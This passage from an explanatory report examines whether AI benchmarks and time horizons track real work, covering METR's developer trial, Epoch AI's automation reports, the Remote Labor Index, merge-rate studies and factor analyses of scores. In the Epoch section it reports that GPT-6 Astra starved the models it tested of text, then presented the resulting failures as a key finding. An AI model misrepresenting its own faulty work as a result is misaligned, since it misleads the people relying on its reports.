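Costa calculates that a comparison of seven systems would have an 80% chance of detecting a change in slope only if the change was at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% change would take about 31 systems measured on both METR versions, or about 23 for a similar comparison between MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A 10% error matters because, at a doubling time of 131 days, it amounts to more than half a doubling after two years.

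### Separating progress from shared distortion

When two measures overlap, the second adds less evidence, but the overlap isn't evidence against either. If the ECI and the time horizon used the same tasks, their agreement would confirm nothing, but models would still be completing tasks that earlier models failed. To show that the trend is wrong, critics need to find a distortion that grows over time, because a constant one leaves the growth rate unchanged. Leaks and training aimed at checkable tasks could both grow this way, but that possibility doesn't show how much of the trend they explain.

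The most useful check would be to give an old model and a new one the same unpublished tasks, at the same time and under the same conditions. Zhu notes that a leaderboard can't provide this comparison. The tasks should include kinds of work that companies don't train on heavily, and experts should mark the results without knowing which model produced them. If the new model's lead were about as large as its index score predicts, leaks and narrow training could not be inflating the trend much. A much smaller lead would suggest that they were inflating it substantially.

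Epoch AI could check how much test design affects the trend by recalculating the ECI so that only benchmarks published before a model's release count towards its score. If capability still rose at the same rate, critics could not attribute the trend to tests designed around the newest models. This would work only for a few years of progress at a time, because models eventually score close to the maximum on old benchmarks.

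Comparing models of about the same age would require a large group, from very small to very large, released within a few months of one another. These models would vary widely in capability but little in age, so a low correlation between tests would be harder to attribute to noise. However, Kearns's result suggests that size could then inflate the correlations, as age does now.

Costa recommends that evaluators keep a standing panel of open-weight models and rerun it whenever they change a test's collection of tasks. The models should be open-weight because anyone who keeps a copy can run the identical system years later, whereas developers can withdraw or alter a closed model. The panel should span the whole range of old scores, since a line relating old scores to new ones has an imprecise slope if it is fitted to models of similar ability.

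## The case that real work shows less progress than tests

Tests could agree with one another for good reasons and still be a poor guide to real work. A measure of useful capability should predict what happens when people give AI the jobs they need done, a property called criterion validity. Sceptics think benchmark scores and time horizons have predicted this badly, and some of the people who build those measures partly agree. Becker and colleagues at METR took their own trial as a sign that AI may be less capable in practice than its benchmark scores imply. Hong, Burnham and Bye of Epoch AI wrote in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that AI keeps mastering new benchmarks while "the actual economic impact of AI seems to be growing more slowly".

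METR's researchers discussed how capable AI is at one date, and Epoch AI's discussed how fast AI's effects are growing. To show that tests overstate the pace of progress, a sceptic would need a fixed sample of real work, marked to the same standard each time, on which AI improved more slowly than its test scores predicted.

METR's time horizon estimate of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview alarmed many people online in May 2026 (Clawdbytes, 2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent AI critic, replied that the measure's 50% success rate is a low bar and doesn't reflect reliable performance, according to PulseAugur's *Gary Marcus*, a machine-written summary of his post.

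Setting a low bar for success makes the horizon much longer. With the steepness of 0.6 from the earlier worked example, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of about three hours and a 99% horizon of under five minutes. The last figure is rough, because the logistic curve may not hold so far from its middle. But as long as the steepness stays the same from model to model, a 99% horizon doubles as often as a 50% one. Marcus's objection therefore lowers the whole trend line without flattening it. The objection would bear on the pace of progress only if the steepness were falling in newer models, because their 50% horizons would then be growing faster than their 99% horizons.

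### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

Earlier research had mostly found that AI makes programmers faster, but Becker and colleagues saw weaknesses in that research. Laboratory studies had reported speedups of 21% and 56% on artificial tasks. In the study that found 56%, developers had to write a very basic web server that passed a set of visible tests. Studies of real work had reported gains of 14% to 51%, but these were gains in lines of code, saved changes or pull requests (changes submitted for review). AI can raise all these counts without getting more work done, for instance by writing longer code or splitting one change into several.

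In METR's trial, sixteen developers listed real bugs, features and other tasks in large open-source projects to which they already contributed. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it, and only then was a simulated coin flip used to decide whether they could use AI on it. They completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it disallowed. They worked in whatever order they liked, put the code through the project's usual review, made the changes reviewers asked for, and reported how long it had all taken. METR paid them $150 an hour.

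On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, the developers could use any AI tools they chose, or none. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. On the other tasks, they could use a search engine but not generative AI, including autocomplete based on a language model.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure corrects for that. Some slowdown is likely, since the interval excludes zero, but its size is quite uncertain. It could be too small to matter to an employer or large enough to turn eight hours of work into eleven.

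These developers knew their projects unusually well, having worked on them for five years on average. The typical project had over a million lines of code and strict standards for contributions. Becker and colleagues say their result is consistent with substantial speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. They examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The tools date from early 2025, and METR has since run another trial with newer ones.

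The trial can't contradict a trend, but it does challenge a common assumption about the level, that models with such impressive scores must already have been saving skilled programmers time. METR gave 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts details of the design and the projects, then asked them to predict the result. On average, the economics experts predicted that AI would cut completion times by 39%, and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%. Nobody had a tested way to convert test scores into time saved, so the experts had to make their own conversion. The time-horizon formula applies to a model working alone and doesn't cover a person working with one. So the trial counts more against the informal inference that most people make from benchmark charts than against the scores themselves.

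### Felt and measured speed

The developers misjudged the effect even after experiencing it. The table applies each of the trial's estimates to a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

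By this calculation, AI-assisted tasks took the developers about one and a half times as long as they believed. Their forecasts for individual tasks still had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones.

The measured result comes from times that the developers reported for each task, so their own records differ from their overall impression. This can happen because no developer does the same task both with and without AI, and therefore none sees the comparison directly. The difference appears only when someone averages over many tasks.

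If this error is common, workers' survey estimates of the time AI saves them are weak evidence of how much it does save. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes a similar mismatch in 2025. Most respondents to DORA, a survey of software professionals, felt that AI had made them more productive, while records from the company Faros AI showed a steep rise in the time spent reviewing code. This comparison is less direct than METR's, because someone can write code faster while colleagues spend longer checking it.

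The gap also gives the sceptics only limited support. If the same workers felt 20% faster one year and 50% faster the next, something would probably have improved, even if both numbers were too high.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, began testing leading models on work its staff had done. He started with three tasks, including work like his own, and wrote on Epoch AI's site that he spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get AI agents to do it unaided. He chose tasks he expected to be hard for AI because they needed long-range planning, creativity or taste. The agents failed all three, though Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

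Hong and colleagues expanded the exercise into the Epoch Automation Reports, which cover five categories of Epoch AI's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, as staff do. Epoch AI marks the results against a checklist of what it would expect from an employee, and a score of 100% means it could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the six models in October 2026 with an average of 65%.

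Hong and colleagues describe a 65% score as "still a failed task". If an employee had submitted any of the outputs, it would have been sent back for revision or been unusable. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily. Both models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgment.

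A second report, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published on 17 November, tested six models on real Epoch AI tasks and found that none met the standard for an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the two highest ECI scores. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same day and, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), listed strong results on professional work. OpenAI says the model answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. This is compatible with Epoch AI's result, because questions with one right answer belong to the clearly defined work on which models already did better in October.

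The top two models on the ECI both fail at Epoch AI. This is consistent with their rank, because the index only compares models with one another, and the best available model may still not be good enough. A high position on the index is therefore not a sign that a model can take over a job.

The employee standard also measures progress poorly, because a model that rises from 65% to 95% of the rubric fails both times. And Epoch AI removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first try and Epoch AI now partly automates it. This makes sense for finding out what AI can't yet do, but it holds the average down. If a model scores 100% on one task and 65% on five others, its average is 71% with the easy task and 65% without it. If Epoch AI retired every task as models mastered it, the average might never rise much, however many tasks it automated. Keeping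 the old tasks in the average or publishing the number retired would give a better record of the trend.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to the fixed sample of work that someone sceptical about the pace of progress would need. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI developed the index, which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Remote Labor Index*. It contains 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, professionals spent more than 6,000 hours on the projects, which were worth over $140,000 in total. The average project was therefore worth nearly $600 and took at least 25 hours, well above the 16 hours at which METR's own measurements become unreliable.

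An AI agent attempts each project from start to finish, and human judges compare the result with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 0.8% (Jones, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, 2025).

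Progress looked slow in June 2026, when HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* reported that the figure had "barely moved" and was still below 5%. Within weeks, the Center for AI Safety published much higher scores. The table converts the percentages into approximate numbers of projects.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (best in October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
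| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork (previous leader) | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The Fable 5 figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, while The Decoder reported 16.1%. By either figure, the top score rose more than sixfold in about eight months.

Luck could easily explain the difference between 6 and 10 projects, but not the difference between 6 and 38. Lenient judging wouldn't explain the larger difference either. If the judges wrongly accepted 2% of failed projects, that would add about five successes, which is most of Manus's score but little of Fable 5's. Some of the rise may come from better software around the models, since Manus and Claude Cowork are agent products with their own tools. That still counts as progress for someone who wants to know what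 AI can do at work.

HCAMag's reading shows how easily people can misjudge the pace of progress from a hard test. Suppose capability rises steadily and the automation rate follows the same S-shaped curve as the ECI formula. If each step of progress adds one unit to α(C − D), a rate that starts at 2.5% rises to 6.5%, then 16%, then 34%. The first step adds 4 points and the third adds 18, although the model improved equally each time. Slow growth in scores near the bottom of a hard test is therefore weak evidence that capability is growing slowly, and the later jump doesn't prove that progress has sped up.

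The index supports the sceptics about how capable AI is now, since Fable 5 still fell short of the professional's standard on about five projects in six. But the index has been rising, which is evidence against the claim that only test scores have improved. This doesn't mean it has risen as fast as the ECI or the time horizon.

The index probably makes real jobs look easier than they are. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed it with two other tests of professional work, GDPval and APEX-Agents. They expect progress on these tests to correlate with real usefulness, but they note that the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. An employee often has to work out what the task is. Even a high score would therefore not show that AI could do a whole job unaided, which makes a low score stronger evidence that it can't.

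### Tests that current models nearly always fail

Newer tests include some of the messiness that these projects leave out. GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. In one finance exercise, a model has to find the facts it needs in about 2,000 files on a mock company acquisition. The best model scored 12% overall, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*.

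Sceptics can fairly cite this against claims that AI is ready to replace analysts or lawyers. It is weaker evidence about work as a whole, because SemiAnalysis didn't try to sample the economy evenly. It picked the fields where the most advanced models should matter most (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). Safety filters also lowered some models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment by causing refusals, which are a different kind of failure from bad work.

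The pass mark matters as much as the choice of tasks. On AA-Briefcase, a test of realistic office work, Claude Fable 5 came first but fully solved only 3% of tasks, as The Decoder reported. The stronger models usually met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources. If one missed detail fails the whole task, fairly good work can get a very low score. For example, if each task had 20 requirements, a model that met each one 84% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 20 on about 3% of tasks. At 95%, it would meet all 20 on 36% of tasks. The strict score should matter to a client who can't use a report with one serious error, but it exaggerates how much the model still has to improve, and later it will exaggerate how suddenly the model improved.

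In some studies, workers judge whether AI's output is usable, not whether it matches the best professional work. *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks* (Bove, 2026) describes an MIT study that found most of the output "minimally sufficient", a modest level of quality. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) examined the trend, using over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. It found that AI had mostly improved continuously and across a broad range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps on narrow groups of them. The study covers only tasks that a language model could attempt in text, so it leaves out much of what people do at work. But on the tasks it does cover, experienced workers have seen AI get better, which is hard to explain if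 the progress exists only on tests.

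## The case that tests and field results can both be right

METR measured both the rapid growth in time horizons and the slowdown among experienced developers, two results that seem to conflict. When it published the developer trial in July 2025, it proposed three possible explanations: the trial may understate what AI can do, the benchmarks may overstate it, or both may be right about different kinds of task.

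METR's researchers have since explained in some detail how the tests and the field results could both be right. A time horizon measures how well an AI does when working alone on self-contained tasks that a program grades, whereas the trial timed experts getting changes accepted into projects they knew well. An AI could do well on those tasks and still give the experts little help.

Some evidence also suggests that the trial understates AI's ability. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, puts the probability of a slowdown at only 66% to 79% and finds the data compatible with large speedups as well as large slowdowns. Becker adds that METR uses a lot of effort and computing to get the best out of a model when it measures time horizons, and that the Cursor editor of early 2025 may not have drawn out the same ability. He also considered whether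 paying developers by the hour had weakened their incentive to hurry, but saw no convincing sign of this in the recordings. Allowing for these doubts could shrink the estimated slowdown or even remove it. But for the experts' forecasts to be right, the trial would have to have missed a very large benefit, because the experts predicted completion times about half as long as those measured.

### Passing the tests and passing review

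The automatic tests in coding benchmarks are often the ones a human developer wrote for the original change. People who maintain a project also care whether the code is readable, documented and easy to build on.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two standards on 18 tasks from two of the projects in the trial, which had taken the human developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human developers' tests in 38% of attempts (±19 points). METR staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand and judged that none could be merged into the project without changes. Only four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting rules, and one still got the core of the task wrong.

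METR suggested that this helps to explain why a model with a one-hour horizon didn't speed up developers whose tasks often took about an hour. But METR's estimates of repair time, taken at face value, explain only why AI would save less time than its test scores suggest, not why it would slow developers down. Its staff thought a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Compared with 78 minutes to do the task by hand, a 42-minute repair still saves 36 minutes. Prompting the agent, waiting for it and reading its code would have to take more than 36 minutes to slow developers down at all, and about 51 minutes to produce a 19% slowdown. METR calls the repair estimates very rough, and the original developers didn't make them.

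In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes (pull requests, or PRs) written by five models. Most of these changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and they were not told who or what had written any of the changes. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, which shows how much these decisions vary. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scored 50%.

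Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic ones, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would not have merged about half the changes that passed the tests. The models had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. METR therefore doesn't claim the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better prompting might fix many of the faults.

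Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write such tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. METR looked for this error in a sample of 27 tasks and found it in one. Lenient marking seems to be the larger problem, at least in SWE-bench Verified.

The maintainers' scores also rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic scores. The standard error is 5.5, so the true difference could be zero. When METR kept only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The maintainers' scores rose more slowly on the Sphinx and pytest projects but, if anything, faster on scikit-learn.

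Even a reliable difference in points per year wouldn't show that the tests were becoming more misleading. Suppose maintainers always accept half the changes that pass. If the pass rate rises 20 points, from 40% to 60%, the acceptance rate rises only 10 points, from 20% to 30%, even though a passing change is as likely to be accepted as before.

Time horizons are a better way to compare growth, and METR calculated them under both standards.

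| Model | 50% horizon, automatic tests | 50% horizon, maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

By METR's unrounded figures, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon is about seven times as long under automatic marking as under the maintainers' decisions. From the first model to the last, the horizon doubled about 3.6 times under automatic marking and twice under the maintainers' decisions. METR warns against reading this as slower progress in usable code. SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, so the horizons are partly extrapolated, and the confidence interval for the difference in doubling time runs from −158 months to 2 months. The study gives strong evidence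 that tests overstate the level of usable ability, but almost no evidence about whether they overstate how fast it grows.

A count of merged changes can miss progress. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of changes that maintainers accepted barely rose, but many more of the rejected changes worked and were rejected only for code quality. A developer would probably find those easier to fix.

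### Converting horizons into a maintainer's time

METR bases its horizons on how long tasks take skilled people who are new to them. Becker compares these people to a good engineer in the first days of a job. The trial's developers may therefore be able to do a much harder task in an hour than a newcomer could.

The best evidence on the size of this effect comes from four fixes to METR's own software, for which Kwa and colleagues timed both maintainers and contractors. Maintainers took 5, 20, 5 and 5 minutes, and contractors took 81, 113, 69 and 93 minutes. In total, contractors took about ten times as long (356 minutes against 35). This ratio is rough because it rests on only four fixes, the contractor did a slightly different version of one of them, and the contractor's work on the 20-minute fix wasn't good enough to merge.

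Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour. If contractors take ten times as long as maintainers, that is about 6 minutes of a maintainer's time (3 to 11 minutes across the four fixes). The trial's tasks took its developers two hours on average, 20 times as long. Under the time-horizon formula, with the steepness of 0.6 from the earlier example, a model should succeed on 35% of two-hour tasks if its horizon is one hour, but only 7% if its horizon is six minutes. On the lower estimate, it is unsurprising that AI did little to help.

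The simplest of METR's fixes shows how much a maintainer's knowledge can help. It involved adding comments to ten files and took a maintainer less than five minutes, yet three models failed at it in all 30 attempts. Contractors had trouble because they often didn't know the project's tools, whereas the models knew the tools but struggled with the wider codebase. Contractors' times still predicted the models' success fairly well, but the sample was small, so that could be partly luck.

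The 18 tasks in METR's *Research Update* make the tenfold conversion harder to accept. People who knew those projects took 78 minutes on average, so an agent with a six-minute horizon should succeed about 10% of the time, and one with an unconverted one-hour horizon about 44%. The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, which is much closer to the second prediction. METR also concluded that, for core functionality, these tasks were no harder for the agent than METR's own hour-long tasks. But none of the 15 reviewed submissions met the stricter standard of being mergeable, and that result fits the 10% prediction much better.

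The tenfold ratio may partly reflect stricter marking. METR's maintainers scored the models' fixes by hand, as if reviewing pull requests, so the models may have done poorly as much because of the standard as because they lacked knowledge. If so, it would be a mistake to discount a horizon once for context and again for marking. A tenfold and a sevenfold discount together would cut a one-hour horizon to less than a minute, which seems too short for an agent that wrote working code for more than a third of these tasks.

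The trial offers some direct support for the role of context. Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed developers more on tasks they already knew well, and developers said that the tools missed unwritten knowledge about the project. The researchers also found evidence for three other causes of the slowdown, which were the size of the projects, AI's low reliability and the developers' excessive optimism. They stress that the trial was too small to test any of the five causes separately.

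Real work is also messier than most benchmark tasks. Kwa and colleagues counted how many of 16 awkward features, such as a limited resource or a changing environment, each of their longer tasks had. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8. They thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra feature lowered models' success rates by about 8 percentage points, after allowing for task length. But on tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier half and the cleaner half. We should expect this if models do worse on real work than on tests but improve at a similar pace on both. The result is good evidence only for mildly messy tasks, since none of the tasks was as messy as a research project.

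### When handing over a task saves time

An AI that often succeeds can still waste its user's time. Suppose a developer gives a task to an AI, checks the result, and repairs it if it is wrong. The expected time is

T = a + c + (1 − p) × r

where a is the time spent prompting and waiting, c is the time spent checking, p is the AI's chance of success and r is the time a repair takes. Handing over the task pays when T is less than the time the developer would need to do it by hand.

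A newcomer might need 60 minutes to do a task by hand. With AI, prompting and waiting take 5 minutes, checking takes 15, and after a failure the newcomer starts again from scratch. T is then 20 + 60 × (1 − p), and AI saves time if it succeeds more than a third of the time. A maintainer could do the same task by hand in 20 minutes and check the AI's work in 10. For the maintainer, T is 15 + 20 × (1 − p), so the AI has to succeed more than 75% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show how the same model could speed up a newcomer and slow down an expert. Its success rate could also rise for years, from 30% to 70% say, without saving the expert any time.

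Some work needs far higher success rates. In its note on the limits of time horizons, METR says that tasks where errors are damaging and hard to spot may need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating. The formula can give a similar figure if the newcomer skips the check and a missed error later adds 50 hours of work. T is then 5 + 3,000 × (1 − p) minutes, so the AI has to succeed more than about 98% of the time to beat an hour of work by hand. Becker suggests a similar threshold, 95% to 99%, for developers to accept AI's code quickly without much checking. He offers this as an explanation, since the trial didn't measure it.

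Some tasks don't need high reliability. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis contrasts an autopilot, where the last fraction of a percent may be what matters, with scientific breakthroughs, where any success could be transformative. A 50% horizon may understate AI's value when people can try many times and easily recognise a good answer.

Recordings from the trial show some of the extra work that came with using AI. When AI was allowed, developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. If a task took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, this reviewing, cleaning up and waiting would take about 16 minutes, nearly as much as the 19 extra. They also spent time writing prompts. All this took enough time to account for the slowdown if AI saved little time on the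 rest of the work.

However, even if using AI takes a lot of time, that can't explain a slowdown by itself. Developers who correctly judged when AI would help would have used it only then and been no slower than before. A real slowdown therefore also requires misjudgment, which the developers' forecasts and later estimates suggest.

The formula also treats each task as separate. Becker describes a person with two connected tasks, only one of which AI can do. If the second task depends on understanding how the first was done, the person has to study the AI's work before continuing, and it can be quicker to do both by hand. For a related reason, METR warns that doubling a model's horizon doesn't double the work it automates. The model may need help half as often, but the remaining failures will probably be more complex and take longer to fix.

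### What would refute this explanation

A defender of this view could cite marking, context, messiness or reliability to explain almost any disappointing result after the event, so the explanation needs to make predictions that could fail.

If a maintainer's knowledge makes a constant tenfold difference, real work in familiar projects should lag behind the published horizons by 3.3 doublings. That is about 14 months at a doubling time of 131 days, or 23 months at seven months per doubling. METR's estimate of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview would correspond to more than an hour and a half of a maintainer's time, not far below the average length of a task in the trial. If similar developers on similar tasks still saved no time with models of that strength, missing context would no longer be a good explanation. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, but METR (2026)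 considers its data unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI.

Researchers could also change one condition at a time. They could randomly assign access to AI among both newcomers to a project and its maintainers, on small tasks that only need to pass automatic tests. If the explanation is right, newcomers should gain much more than maintainers. If they didn't, or if nobody gained on tasks well within the model's horizon, that would be strong evidence against the explanation.

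A stricter test would be to predict a trial's result. METR says that converting a horizon into a speedup requires knowing how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code themselves, and that screen recordings or logs could show this. Researchers could measure those times in a pilot group and publish the speedup they expect before the main trial begins, so that they could not choose a convenient mix of reasons afterwards.

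The explanation would also fail as an account of the pace of progress if the gap kept growing. If horizons based on automatic tests doubled several more times while horizons based on maintainers' decisions stayed at a few minutes, both might still be accurate for what they measure. But people who use the published trend to judge how fast AI is becoming useful would overestimate the pace, as the sceptics claim. METR's merge study is too imprecise to show whether the gap was growing even up to its last model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025.

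## Whether one general factor lies behind the scores

The ECI's single score for each model is adequate only if one underlying dimension accounts for most of the differences among models' scores. Researchers test this by applying principal component analysis and factor analysis to the models' scores. Factor analysis dates to 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general ability, *g*, to explain it.

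### How the methods work

The invented scores below show the calculation for four models and three tests.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| C | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| D | 90% | 70% | 80% |

Each test has a mean of 50%, so A's scores are 20, 40 and 30 points below the mean. The squares of all twelve differences from the mean add up to 6,800, which is the total variation to explain.

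Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of the tests that spreads the models out most. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are a model's differences from the mean on the three tests, its score on the component is

t = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, with w₁² + w₂² + w₃² = 1

The method chooses the weights that make the sum of t² over all the models as large as possible. The condition on the weights prevents the sum from being increased just by making the weights larger. Putting all the weight on maths gives a sum of 2,400, while equal weights of 0.577 give 6,000, the maximum for this table. The first component is therefore each model's average score on a different scale, and it accounts for 6,000 ÷ 6,800, or 88%, of the variance.

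The other 12% comes from differences between the models' scores and their averages. The models average 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, which matches their science scores exactly. But A and D scored 10 points above their averages on maths and 10 points below on coding, while B and C did the reverse. A second component, with a positive weight on maths and a negative weight on coding, captures this pattern. It has to be uncorrelated with the first, so it shows whether a model is relatively better at maths or coding, not how strong it is overall.

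Two components reproduce this table exactly. Reproducing real data exactly takes many more, most of which reflect noise. To decide how many to keep, researchers often use parallel analysis, which repeats the calculation on random data of the same shape and keeps only the components that are larger than chance would produce.

Factor analysis treats each score as a general factor multiplied by the test's "loading", plus a remainder that belongs to that test alone. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes its purpose as separating shared variance from variance specific to one test. Principal component analysis makes no such separation, so it usually reports a larger share. Suppose that every pair among three tests has a correlation of 0.64. Factor analysis gives each test a loading of 0.8 and the factor a share of 0.8², or 64%. The first principal component gets 76%. In general, if p tests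 have an average correlation of r, the first component's share is at least

r + (1 − r)/p

The second term is large when there are few tests. A 90% share from five tests is therefore weaker evidence of a general factor than it sounds, and shares from different studies aren't directly comparable.

### Studies of language models since 2023

In the earliest of these studies, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models of the GPT-3 generation and concluded that three factors, rather than a single ability, lay behind the scores. They interpreted the factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). With so few models, the fit was poor. One standard index of fit was 0.70, and researchers usually want at least 0.90.

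The three-factor result is closer to a single general factor than it first appears. The three factors were correlated with one another, at up to 0.51. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, so by the formula above, one principal component would have accounted for at least 58% of the variance. The best sign that the three abilities were distinct is the effect of instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions. Tuned models tended to do better on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and worse on language modelling (−0.50), which a single ability could hardly explain.

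Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a strong general factor in the scores of 591 models from a public leaderboard. It accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% for the general factor in people. Some later papers give 85%, including *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), which cites an earlier version of Ilić's work for that figure.

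Ilić and Gignac expected four separate abilities beneath the general one, as in a leading theory of human intelligence, but that structure gave no sensible solution. A single factor didn't fit well either. The fit became acceptable only after they added a smaller factor for knowledge and reading and allowed extra correlation within three pairs of tests. The study therefore supports a dominant general factor, but not the idea that one number is enough to describe the scores.

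Ruan and colleagues ran a principal component analysis of the scores and found that the first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance. The second mainly reflected maths and coding, and the third mainly programming. Within each family of models, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

These three studies cover models that are now several generations old. Later work has mostly confirmed the strong first factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that one factor described a set of leaderboard tests, though some pairs of tests were still related after accounting for it. For example, models that did well on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, tended to do worse on TruthfulQA, a test of resisting common misconceptions, than the general factor predicted. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive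 Abilities* (2026) also found one factor in a large sample of widely used models, and on that basis criticized many popular benchmarks for measuring the same thing.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) covers the widest range of tests, with scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Because 77% of the possible scores were missing, the paper calculates variance shares only for smaller groups of models that all had scores on the same tests.

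| Study | Models | Tests | Method | First factor's share | Share with more factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | 33% | 82% (three) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | 66% | – |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Principal components | Nearly 80% | About 97% (three) |
| Epoch AI | Those with 8 or more scores | ECI tests created since 2023 | Principal components | About 50% | – |
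| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% | – |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | 90% | 97% (two) |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 6 to 42 | 4 to 13 | Principal components | 78% to 90% | 91% to 98% (two) |

Burnell and colleagues' 33% is low partly because their method spreads the shared variance over three correlated factors. Epoch AI's figure of about half is more informative. Its tests include video, computer use and a factory-building game as well as maths and coding, and more varied tests should have less in common. Epoch AI's exact share is uncertain because it had to fill in missing scores using those of similar models.

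The weaker correlations Krakauer found among newer models could mean that the general factor is fading. It explained 92% of the variance in scores among his eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among his four newest. However, an analysis of four models can have at most three components, so the first would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were unrelated. The much larger sample of 156 models still showed a single dominant factor in 2026.

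### What the second factor captures

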